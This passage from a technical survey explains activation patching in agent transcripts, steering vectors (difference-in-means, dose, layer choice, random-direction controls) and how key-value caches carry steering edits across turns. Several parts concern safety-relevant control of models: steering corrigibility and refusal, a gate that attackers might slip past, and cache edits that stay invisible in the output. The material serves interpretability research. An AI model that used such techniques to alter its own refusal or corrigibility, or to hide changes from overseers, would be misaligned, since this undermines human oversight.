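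The results on the John and Mary sentences suggest that this happens because noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. On clean sentences, the name mover heads put 58 per cent of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 26 per cent on the right name and 21 per cent on the wrong one. Patching an earlier group of heads restored the full logit difference when the corruption was a name swap, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that noise always exaggerates the peak, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper one. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters.

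The choice of swap matters too, because patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every variant of the method found all three name mover heads. In an agent, changing a status in the tool result from "shipped" to "pending" traces the status. Replacing the whole result with an error message also traces whether the tool worked, so the sweep mixes the two.

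Backup components make important parts look minor. Some heads do little until a researcher disrupts another head, and then replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. At that rate, disrupting a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. That drop is still visible, but a threshold set for larger effects would exclude it.

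The choice of metric can also hide effects or create false ones. Probability can't fall below zero, so it can miss components that push the model away from the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Probability missed a head known to suppress the right name, while the logit difference detected it. Accuracy is cruder still, since it registers only patches that change whether the answer is right.

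Logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only breaks the model can look like a partial recovery. Such a patch may leave the model with no preference between the two answers, which makes the logit difference 0. In the worked example, that would count as a recovery of $(0+2)/6$, or 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately. If the corrupted answer's logit fell and the clean answer's did not rise, the patch may only have damaged the model.

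Some components matter only when patched together. Meng and colleagues patched several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with summing the effects of single-layer patches, and found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high. Single layers showed only a weak peak. The layers in a window may perform one function jointly, or patching them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the result applies to the whole window and is little evidence about the layer at its centre.

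### Patching between two agent transcripts

The best-controlled agent experiment uses two transcripts that are identical up to one tool result. The researcher runs the agent once, edits a fact in a copy of that tool result, and builds both prompts from stored token IDs so that nothing else changes.

The score has to match the decision being studied. If the model is choosing between calling a tool and answering, scoring at the last prompt token is enough, as in the sweep above. If it is choosing between two tools or two arguments, the calls usually begin with the same marker and formatting, so the researcher feeds both runs this shared beginning and scores the first token at which the calls differ.

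Reasoning complicates patching. In the running example, the model writes 50 tokens of reasoning before its second tool call. If both runs receive the clean run's reasoning, the model may take the conclusion from that text in the corrupted run, which shrinks the gap between the runs. If the model writes new reasoning in each run, the texts diverge, and positions after 1,100 no longer match. Switching reasoning off solves both problems, but it means studying a somewhat different agent.

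Tool results of different lengths cause a similar mismatch. Suppose the corrupted result is five tokens shorter. Its prompt ends at position 1,095, which in the clean prompt is still inside the tool result. A hook that copies by index would take a vector from inside the clean tool result and put it where the model begins generating its next action. The patch would probably have a large but meaningless effect.

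The best way to keep positions aligned is to use a replacement with the same number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokeniser because words of equal length can split into different numbers of tokens. When that isn't possible, the researcher can patch only positions that have the same role in both transcripts, such as the last token of the tool result and the last prompt token. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, patching residual vectors still works fairly well after a small shift in position, because the model applies the rotation afterwards. It doesn't work well for keys captured after the rotation, since they still encode the old position. Padding the shorter result with filler restores the alignment but makes the text less natural.

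A patch to the tool result has to run during the prefill of the second call, because the model computes the residual stream for those tokens only then. A hook that starts at the first generated token is too late. When the patch runs during prefill, every later layer computes its keys and values at the patched position from the patched vector, and all later tokens can attend to them.

The two hooks below patch position 850 (index 849). The clean run is a single forward pass without generation.

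```python
clean = {}

def save(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    clean["h"] = h[:, 849].detach().clone()

def patch(module, inputs, output):
    is_tuple = isinstance(output, tuple)
    h = (output[0] if is_tuple else output).clone()
    if h.shape[1] == 1100:                 # prefill only
        h[:, 849] = clean["h"]
    return (h, *output[1:]) if is_tuple else h
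```

The code assumes that the prefill covers the whole prompt. If a server holds the first 699 tokens in its cache, the tensor has 401 rows and the status is at index 150. If the cache also holds the tool result, the hook never receives position 850, and the patch has no effect and raises no error. Patching runs should start with an empty cache.

### What patching has found in tool-calling models

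The simplest case is the choice between calling a tool and answering in text. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues) used prompt pairs that differ by one verb, and patched across the layers of Qwen3-8B at the verb and at the last prompt token. The effect moved from the verb to the last prompt token in deeper layers. Patching the last prompt token at layer 24 made a tool call the most probable response on all the held-out prompts that would otherwise have got a text answer.

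Recovery at that position must reach 100 per cent by the last layer, but it does so as early as layer 24 of 36. The score measures only whether the top token changed, which hides partial effects at earlier layers. Gong and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the verb changed the response, so the figure applies to prompts where the decision is clear-cut. They could identify individual components that contribute, but they needed computation spread widely through the model to reproduce the behaviour closely.

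Bellam's experiment is the closest to the two-transcript design. The agent has to find the location of the code that must change to resolve a software issue. Its first turn contains a scripted search result of ten lines, one of which shows the right location. The corrupted version replaces that location with a distractor of equal token length. The score is the logit of the right location minus that of the distractor, at the first token where they differ inside the agent's `submit` call. Bellam set two conditions before the full run: a gap of more than one logit on at least 60 per cent of tasks, and a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between estimated and real patches.

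| Model | Tasks with a gap above one logit | Rank correlation | Clean run prefers the right code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88% | 0.56 | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 0.61 | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 0.61 | 99.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 80% | 0.43 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 87% | 0.44 | 99% |

Both Gemma models failed the second condition. They feed token embeddings into every layer separately, so patching the residual stream leaves some of the old token's information in place. A sweep on such a model can therefore give values below 1 at the changed token even when the code is correct.

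In the Qwen3 models, each tested on 238 tasks, patching the changed line at a single layer restored a median of 0.85 to 0.98 of the gap through the first three quarters of the layers. In the last quarter, patching the tokens after the search result restored 0.90 to 0.92. Bellam concludes that the shown answer reaches the decision point in small models as well as large ones. The gap already implies this, because the two runs could not otherwise give different logits there. Patching also shows that the answer arrives late, at a similar depth in all three sizes. The sizes differ in how often the model then prefers the right code.

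Bellam also tested whether the heads that patching identified affect what the agent does. For 100 tasks per model, he replaced the outputs of the ten strongest heads with their averages, then did the same to ten random heads from the same layers for comparison. In Qwen3-32B, the share of first actions aimed at the right code fell by 17 percentage points more than with random heads. In Qwen3-4B, the logit difference fell by an extra 2.7, but the actions didn't change. In Qwen3-1.7B, the agent stopped producing valid tool calls, so the test could not isolate a specific effect. Bellam planned these tests after seeing the main results and labels them explanatory, unlike the pre-registered parts of the study.

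Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, found an even wider gap between activations and actions. They studied whether a model represents the fact that one tool call supplied an argument for a later one. They took 80 pairs of transcripts from a customer-service benchmark. The transcripts in each pair began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one such link. They patched the activation at the earlier call during prefill, then applied a probe to the unpatched activation at the later call.

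In Qwen3-32B, patching layer 57 moved the probe's score in the expected direction in 87.5 per cent of pairs, though only by 0.008. Patching layer 41 moved it the wrong way on average, and patching layer 14 had no clear effect. In Llama 3.3 70B, patching two late layers had positive effects of 0.07 to 0.08, but patching the embedding, meant as a control, had an average effect of 0.08 with a wide margin of error. Patching never changed the agent's next tool call in either model.

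Sun and Kazakov claim only that the information travels through the model. Their result doesn't rule out that the agent uses it. They patched the token at the end of one call, but the model could still read the original values directly from the surrounding tool results. Gong and colleagues patched the position that produces the next token, so no later token could reintroduce the original information.

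## Steering vectors and how they are built and injected

Activation patching copies what differs between two particular prompts. Steering represents a difference shared by many pairs of prompts as a single vector, then adds that vector to the model's activations as it processes new inputs. This takes only a few lines of code, but it is harder to choose the layer, token positions and strength, and then to check that the vector has the intended effect.

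### The difference-in-means vector

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for formal language. She writes $n$ pairs of texts on the same topics, one formal and one casual, and captures one activation from each text at the same layer. A simple model of these activations is

$$h_i^+ = c_i + a^+ r + \varepsilon_i^+, \qquad h_i^- = c_i + a^- r + \varepsilon_i^-$$

where $c_i$ is what the two texts share, $r$ is the direction for formality, $a^+$ and $a^-$ are its levels in the two groups, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Subtracting removes $c_i$, and averaging shrinks the noise:

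$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \mu^+ - \mu^- \approx (a^+ - a^-)\,r$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the mean activations of the two groups. If the noise in one pair has length 20 and the useful difference has length 4, a single pair gives mostly noise. Averaging over 100 independent pairs reduces the noise to about 2, and averaging over 400 reduces it to about 1. Averaging doesn't remove other consistent differences between the groups. If the formal texts are always longer, $v$ also contains a direction for text length.

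*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, for most of 36 datasets, the vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector built from 500 pairs. This makes 150 pairs a reasonable starting number, but the similarity only shows that the vector is stable, and it could still point in an unhelpful direction.

Using one vector for every input also assumes that the two groups differ only in their average. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. A single shift is the best solution when both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance. If formal emails and formal legal texts form separate clusters, the average vector may suit neither.

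### From one prompt pair to hundreds

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes Activation Addition, an influential early version that needed only one pair of prompts. The researchers ran two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to equal length, and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations at chosen positions of a new prompt. In GPT-2 XL, a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of outputs with wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent at the best layer.

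Steering had smaller effects on a less artificial task, reducing toxicity. In OPT, an older model from Meta, it lowered an automated toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama 3 8B, it lowered the toxicity score only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, A or B, one of which matches the target behaviour. The researchers captured the residual stream at the answer letter in each prompt, averaged the differences between paired prompts, and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

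They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, with 50 held-out questions for each. For corrigibility, defined here as the model's willingness to let people change it, the 13B model's average probability of giving the corrigible answer was 0.57 without intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for it, 0.83 with the vector, and 0.93 with both. Steering can therefore strengthen the effect of a prompt. It didn't always help, though, and adding the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

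### Adding, removing and setting a direction

Let $u = v/\lVert v\rVert$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let $p = u \cdot h$ be the projection of an activation onto it, which measures how far the activation already points that way. Three edits are common:

$$\text{add:}\quad h' = h + \alpha u$$

$$\text{remove:}\quad h' = h - p\,u$$

$$\text{set to } c\text{:}\quad h' = h + (c - p)\,u$$

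Suppose one token has a projection of 3 and another has −5. Adding $8u$ gives 11 and 3. Removal gives 0 for both, and setting the projection to 8 gives 8 for both. Addition keeps the differences between tokens, while the other two edits erase them along this one direction. Inside a hook, the edits look like this:

```python
u = v / v.norm()
p = (h @ u).unsqueeze(-1)          # one projection per token

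added   = h + dose * u
removed = h - p * u
fixed   = h + (target - p) * u
```

Removal treats a projection of zero as the absence of the behaviour. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that this is often wrong, because typical activations can lie far from zero. They use the average of the negative examples as the reference point instead:

$$h' = h - p\,u + (u \cdot \mu^-)\,u + \alpha v$$

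At $\alpha = 0$ every activation gets the average projection of the negative examples, and at $\alpha = 1$ that of the positive ones. If those averages are 2 and 6, plain removal sets every token's projection to 0, a value that may be rare in either group. In one recurrent model, plain removal produced nonsense, while the corrected formula produced coherent text. The scale is approximate, since in Llama 3 8B Marshall and colleagues got the most consistent control at −0.5 and 1.5 rather than at 0 and 1.

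### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Goodfire trained on its captured activations, offers directions without contrast pairs. It approximates an activation as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active at once:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j$$

The number $f_j(h)$ is the strength of feature $j$, the vector $d_j$ is its direction, and $b$ is a constant. A researcher can add $d_j$ like any other steering vector, or hold the feature at a chosen strength $c$, which researchers call clamping:

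$$h' = h + \left(c - f_j(h)\right) d_j$$

Adding only the change, rather than replacing $h$ with the whole sum, keeps the autoencoder's approximation error out of the model.

One training run on unlabelled text produces thousands of directions, but someone still has to find out what each one represents, usually by asking another language model to describe the texts that activate it. A feature that activates on legal documents may respond to formal language, contracts or numbered clauses, and clamping it may not make the model write formally.

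### How large a dose is

A dose means little without the length of the steering vector and the length of the activation. A vector of length 4 with a coefficient of 2 gives the same edit as a unit vector with a dose of 8. Suppose the residual stream has length, or norm, 50. Then adding a unit vector at dose 8 changes it by

$$\frac{8}{50} = 16\ \text{per cent}$$

If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, the new norm is $\sqrt{50^2 + 8^2} \approx 50.6$, so the edit mostly changes the activation's direction, by about 9 degrees. An edit of the same size would be negligible at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, where Vitenko (2026) measured an average norm of about 900 in *VERS*, because it would be only 0.9 per cent of that norm.

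Vitenko therefore sets the dose as a fraction of each activation's own norm, $h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert u$. At $\alpha = 1$ the added vector is as long as the activation. This makes doses easier to compare between tokens and models, but it doesn't make models equally sensitive. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) lists the strength ranges that an earlier study used for four models, from 3–4 for Mistral-7B to 20–23 for Falcon-7B. Testing several doses on each model is therefore better than copying one from another model.

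Steering at several layers makes the dose larger than it looks, because an injected vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Injecting the same unit vector at dose 8 after ten successive layers can therefore add a total of

$$10 \times 8 = 80$$

to an activation whose norm was 50. That is a change of 160 per cent, although each single injection was only 16 per cent. The real total can be smaller or larger, since the later layers react to the vector and may write against it or reinforce it.

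If each layer uses a different unit vector, the total depends on how similar the vectors are. When every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$, the combined length is $8\sqrt{10 + 90\rho}$, which is 80 for identical vectors, about 59 at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 25 for perpendicular ones. Dividing the dose by ten keeps the total at 8 if the vectors are identical. Edits that set a projection don't accumulate this way, because each one replaces the previous value along the direction.

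### Which positions to steer

Researchers also differ on which token positions to steer. Panickssery and colleagues steer only the tokens after the prompt, others steer every prompt token or only the last one, and Vitenko steers only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning. In the running example, steering the whole first prompt edits 600 vectors in one pass, while steering only its last token edits one. At the same dose, steering the whole prompt is a much bigger intervention because every later token can attend to all 600 edited positions.

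Steering only from position 601 onwards can't affect the first generated token, because its logits come from position 600. If that token decides between a tool call and an ordinary answer, the steering starts one position too late.

### Why the best layer for detection may be wrong for steering

Researchers usually choose a layer by steering at each one in turn and measuring the effect on examples not used in the final test. The wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, steering was most effective around layer 13 for all seven behaviours. Marshall and colleagues found the best results near the middle of their models, while steering at badly chosen layers either had no effect or produced nonsense.

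Testing a probe at each layer takes less compute, but a probe can detect information that later layers don't use. In the invented patching sweep for the order status, a probe could still detect "shipped" at the status token after layer 24. Steering at that token after layer 24 would do little, because most of the information that later layers use has already moved to the last prompt token.

A probe can also rely on a different direction from the one that matters for behaviour. For two Gaussian groups with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier uses

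$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

which favours small but consistent differences. Suppose the groups differ by 4 in one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 4, and by 1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two coordinates vary independently, the classifier gives them weights of 0.25 and 16, so it depends almost entirely on the second. The difference in means points mostly along the first. A layer can therefore make detection easy through a detail that has little influence on the output.

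There is little direct evidence on how the layer where two behaviors become separable relates to the layer where steering works best. In Llama 2 7B, activations for the two kinds of answers to questions about refusal became visibly separable at layer 10, while steering was most effective around layer 13. But Panickssery and colleagues judged the separation from two-dimensional plots and did not set out to compare the two layers, so the three-layer gap is suggestive at most.

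### What happens as the dose rises

The best theoretical account of dose comes from Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly, and it rests on strong assumptions:

- The vocabulary splits into separate concepts of equal size, and every token belongs to exactly one.
- Each context contains tokens from a single concept.
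- A token's probability depends only on whether its concept matches that of the context, and is higher when it does.
- The model assigns each context a freely chosen vector and applies one matrix to get the logits. It has no attention, no layers and no normalisation.
- Training is perfect, so the model's probabilities equal those in the data.

Under these assumptions, the logits equal the log probabilities plus a constant. Adding $\alpha v$ therefore changes the logit of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, plus a constant that affects all tokens equally. $M(z)$ is the token's average log probability in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. After the softmax,

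$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

A token's probability rises as long as $M(z)$ is above the current average of $M$ over the model's predictions. Steering pushes that average up, so most tokens eventually fall behind it. An invented vocabulary of three tokens shows the pattern:

| Dose | Token with $M=2$ | Token with $M=1$ | Token with $M=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
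| 0 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 35% |
| 2 | 71% | 19% | 9% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

The middle token's probability rises and then falls as the dose increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens for every token except those with the highest and lowest $M$. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens within it, and the concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, is U-shaped near zero dose. Its increase there is proportional to the square of the dose, so doubling a small dose roughly quadruples the increase.

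That damage is an average over all text, but Turner and colleagues' wedding vector improved GPT-2 XL's predictions on sentences about weddings.

Real transformers behave differently at high doses because they normalise the residual stream before computing the logits. If $R(\alpha)$ is the later layers' reaction, the logits at a steered position are

$$y(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\right)W^\top$$

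where LN is the normalisation and $W$ is the unembedding matrix. The later layers also normalise their inputs, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. If the researcher steers all positions, the logits approach $\mathrm{LN}(v)W^\top$, which no longer depends on the prompt. The model then produces the same few tokens whatever the user asked. Cross-entropy stops rising at this point, so a flat curve at high doses is a sign that the output has collapsed, not that the model has recovered.

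Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to models of 8 billion parameters. The bumps and the U-shape appeared consistently, but they describe the S-curve prediction as only "more often true than false". One curve for the concept "evil" rose early and then dipped because the language model that judged the outputs had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the early rise.

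A practical way to choose the dose is to find where the output starts to degenerate, then search lower doses for the strongest effect that stays within a fixed quality limit. The best dose depends on the prompt, even in the simplified model, so a single value will be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

### How reliable a fixed vector is

Average results hide a lot of variation between inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the contrastive method to 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the line relating this difference to the multiplier. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended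 behaviour.

Every dataset contained some inputs with a negative slope, and in several datasets almost half the inputs had one. For some behaviours the median slope was near zero, so the vector barely worked. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A" and others when it was "B", even though the researchers had balanced the letters when they built the vectors.

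The vectors usually still worked with different system and user prompts, though less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people mostly want steering for behaviour that the model doesn't already show. Both models are old, and the test used multiple-choice logits rather than free text. Even so, studies should report the share of inputs that move in the wrong direction along with the average effect.

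Even a steering vector that works well on average needs to be compared with a simple instruction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each task had 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that mentioned the bridge but ignored the question scored zero overall.

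Prompting was best at producing concepts, followed by fine-tuning. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but was worse than prompting at producing them. Sparse autoencoders were worse than the difference in means. The only competitive steering method was the one Wu and colleagues introduced, which learns a vector by training on example responses instead of averaging activations.

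AxBench suits prompting because its tasks, such as getting a model to mention a bridge, are easy to request in words. Its results are weaker evidence about behaviour that is hard to request this way, or about a model that might react to the instruction itself. Still, any claim that steering is useful in practice needs a well-written prompt as a baseline.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. They used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and got close to the score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. The result suggests that poor feature selection caused much of the earlier failure. But the method loses some of its appeal, because choosing features this way requires the labelled data that a difference-in-means vector would need.

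### Steering that depends on the input

If one vector at one dose can't suit every input, the natural response is to compute both from the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, do this with a gate $g$ and a vector that both depend on the query's activation $h_q$:

$$h' = h + \lambda\, g(h_q)\, v(h_q)$$

The gate starts from example queries that need steering. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gives a small set of directions $V$ for them. For a new query, the gate measures how much of the activation lies in those directions:

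$$s = \frac{\lVert V^\top(h_q - \mu)\rVert^2}{\lVert h_q - \mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the examples. A high $s$ turns steering on, and a low one reduces it or turns it off. To build the vector, FineSteer groups the differences between preferred and undesired responses into clusters. It then takes a weighted mix of the cluster averages for each query and adds a small learned correction.

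A test on Qwen2.5-7B shows what each part contributes. Truthfulness is the share of misleading questions for which GPT-4 judged the model's answer true. The second column is the share of disguised harmful requests that the model declined.

| Version | Truthful answers | Harmful requests declined | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.4% | 4% | 97% |
| Gate with one fixed vector | 50.9% | 88% | 94% |
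| Query-specific vectors, no gate | 54.8% | 97% | 34% |
| Full FineSteer | 54.3% | 97% | 95% |

The gate matters most for ordinary tasks, where steering without it destroyed the model's ability to do maths. The query-specific vector matters more for truthfulness, probably because false answers have many causes, while a single direction has a large effect on whether a model declines.

On Llama 3 8B, FineSteer raised truthfulness from 45.5 per cent without steering to 62.4 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for the strongest rival method. Weng and colleagues tested only models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that an attacker might write a harmful request that the gate misses. Their main comparisons leave out a plain instruction in the prompt, so they show that FineSteer improves on fixed vectors but not whether it beats prompting. In an agent, a gate would have to work on tool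 results and half-finished tasks as well as user queries.

Abdullaev and colleagues also use clusters. They match clusters in one group of activations to clusters in the other, then shift each new activation by a mix of the differences between matched clusters, giving nearby clusters the most weight. They report better control than with a single vector in models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Both methods have more parts to tune than a fixed vector, so they need to be tested on data not used for tuning.

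### Random-direction controls

Any large enough push can change what a model does. If steering raises the rate of a behaviour from 20 to 50 per cent, part of the rise may come from disturbing the model rather than from the meaning of the vector. A random-direction control repeats the intervention with random vectors of equal length, at the same layers, positions and doses. If the random vectors raise the rate to 35 per cent on average, the direction itself accounts for 15 of the 30 points:

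$$E(\alpha) = B(v,\alpha) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} B(r_k,\alpha)$$

Here $B$ is the rate of the behaviour and $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are the random vectors. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4{,}096}$, or ±0.016, with the steering vector. At dose 8, it therefore changes the projection onto the steering vector by only about 0.13.

One random vector isn't enough as a control, because it might happen to have an unusual effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) uses at least five in each condition and compares the real and random effects at every dose. Five give a useful average but a weak significance test, because a real vector that works no better than a random one still has a one in six chance of beating all five. With 19 random vectors, that chance falls to one in 20.

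Random vectors are also a weak control, because a random direction may be unlike anything the model normally computes and may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control uses a vector for an unrelated concept. Another shuffles the positive and negative labels before computing the difference in means. Both vectors are scaled to the same length as the steering vector. If these vectors also produce the behaviour, the effect is not specific to the concept.

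### Checking that the output is still coherent

A permissive judge can count a stream of concept words as success, so coherence needs to be measured separately at every dose. A common check is to compute the cross-entropy of the steered text under the unsteered model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B raised this kind of measure at higher doses, and a judge's coherence ratings fell accordingly. The comparison used the first 50 tokens because response lengths differed widely between conditions. Cross-entropy can miss repetition because a phrase becomes easy to predict once the model has written it several times, so it is useful to count repeated phrases as well.

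Tests of a steering vector have to include difficult tasks, because easy ones can miss its side effects. Vitenko built a vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B check its own work less. On a standard set of school maths problems, it cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8 per cent and accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across the model sizes he tested. At full steering strength, the small model also switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its attempts at hard problems.

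Dropping incoherent outputs before the analysis hides how often steering makes the output unusable. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), the measured effect of steering towards an emotional state grew with the dose, but at the highest dose only 72 per cent of outputs were parseable in one experiment and 77 per cent in the other. Suppose 72 of 100 outputs are parseable and 54 of those show the target behaviour. The rate is then 75 per cent of parseable outputs but 54 per cent of all attempts. Both rates belong in the results, especially for an agent, where an unparseable output may be a failed tool call that ends the episode.

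## What the key–value cache does to capture and steering across turns

An edit to an activation can keep affecting the model after the hook that made it is removed. The key–value cache stores the keys and values computed while the hook was active, and later tokens attend to them. In an agent, the effect of a steering vector therefore depends on what the software does with the cache between turns.

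### How an edit enters the cache

Suppose a hook adds $\alpha u$ to the residual stream after layer 15 at position 650, in the middle of the first response of the running example. The researcher then removes the hook. In Llama 3 8B, this happens:

1. Layers 1 to 15 compute their keys and values for token 650 before the edit, so their cache entries are normal.
2. The hook changes layer 15's output from $h$ to $h + \alpha u$.
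3. Layer 16 computes a key and a value from the changed vector, and the engine stores both.
4. Layer 16 adds its own output to the stream, which still contains $\alpha u$. Layers 17 to 32 therefore also store changed keys and values.
5. The hook is gone by the time the tool result arrives, but token 701 attends to position 650 like any other earlier token.

Seventeen of the 32 layers now hold altered entries for token 650, which is 34,816 of its 65,536 cached numbers. At layer 16, the output of one attention head for token 701 is

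$$o_{701} = a'_{701,650}\,v'_{650} + \sum_{j \neq 650} a'_{701,j}\,v_j$$

where $v'_{650}$ is the altered value. The weights $a'$ differ from the normal ones because the altered key changes one score, and the softmax then rescales all the others. Token 701 leaves layer 16 with a slightly different residual stream, so its own cache entries differ from layer 17 onwards, and later tokens attend to those too.

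In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this persistence. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, and wrote both sides of the first turn in advance. They steered layers 21 to 42 towards a concept such as "death" or "programming" while the model built the cache for that turn. Then they removed the steering vector, added a second user message asking whether someone had injected a concept, and measured the probability of "yes". Because the text was identical with and without steering, any difference in that probability had to come through the cache.

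With a plain question, the probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also included a document explaining how information travels through the cache, it rose from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Random noise of the same length had almost no effect. In the best of 24 prompt conditions, the researchers could also read from layer 62 which of nine concepts they had injected. Their readings were correct 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

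Whether this counts as introspection is disputed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) accepts that the effects of steering persist in the cache but points out that the model may not recognise them. Persistence alone is enough to cause trouble in agent experiments, because the leftover edit also shifted answers to unrelated questions. The shift was under 0.2 percentage points on simple factual questions but reached 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. An edited cache can also look unedited from the output alone, as the 0.1-point change under the plain question shows.

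This intervention was strong, covering 22 layers, and was tested one turn later. An edit to a few tokens in one layer will probably matter less, especially as the context grows. If attention were spread evenly over 1,880 tokens, 178 edited tokens would receive 9.5 per cent of it. In a context of 100,000 tokens, they would receive 0.2 per cent. Real attention is far from even, so these figures only indicate the trend.

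### How many tokens remain edited in the third turn

Now suppose the hook is active only during decode, for the whole episode. At the start of the third response, the context holds 1,880 tokens, and the hook has acted on 178 of them, at positions 601 to 699 and 1,101 to 1,179. It missed tokens 700 and 1,180, the last ones sampled in their turns, because the model processed each in the next turn's prefill.

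This count assumes that the program kept the cache. If it discards the cache and processes the transcript again, the result depends on the state of the hook during that pass:

| Between turns | Tokens edited directly | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cache kept, hook active only during decode | 178 | What happens when edits build up over everything the agent writes? |
| Transcript re-encoded with the hook off | 0 | Does the text written under steering change later behaviour on its own? |
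| Transcript re-encoded with the hook on for the agent's own tokens | 180 | What happens when all of the agent's past output is steered? |
| Transcript re-encoded with the hook on everywhere | 1,880 | What happens when instructions and tool results are steered too? |

A paper could describe any of the four rows as "steering at layer 15, dose 8". The number of edited tokens differs more than tenfold between the first and last rows, so a dose tuned under one policy may be far too strong or too weak under another.

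In the first row, the hook also indirectly changes the activations of the other 1,102 tokens from position 601 onwards, which are mostly tool results. This happens in the layers after the hook, where these tokens attend to edited positions. Re-encoding with the hook off removes these indirect changes as well.

A decode-only hook starts too late to affect token 601, the first token of the first response. It also misses position 1,100, which produces token 1,101, the first token of the second response, but by then the steered first response is in the context. If the program kept the cache, position 1,100 attends to the edited keys and values of 99 tokens, so both the edits and the text of the first response can influence token 1,101. If the program re-encoded the transcript with the hook off, only the text can influence it. When the first token of a response determines whether the model calls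 a tool or answers, a decode-only hook may therefore seem to have no effect on that choice in turn 1 but start working in turn 2, even with the same vector and dose.

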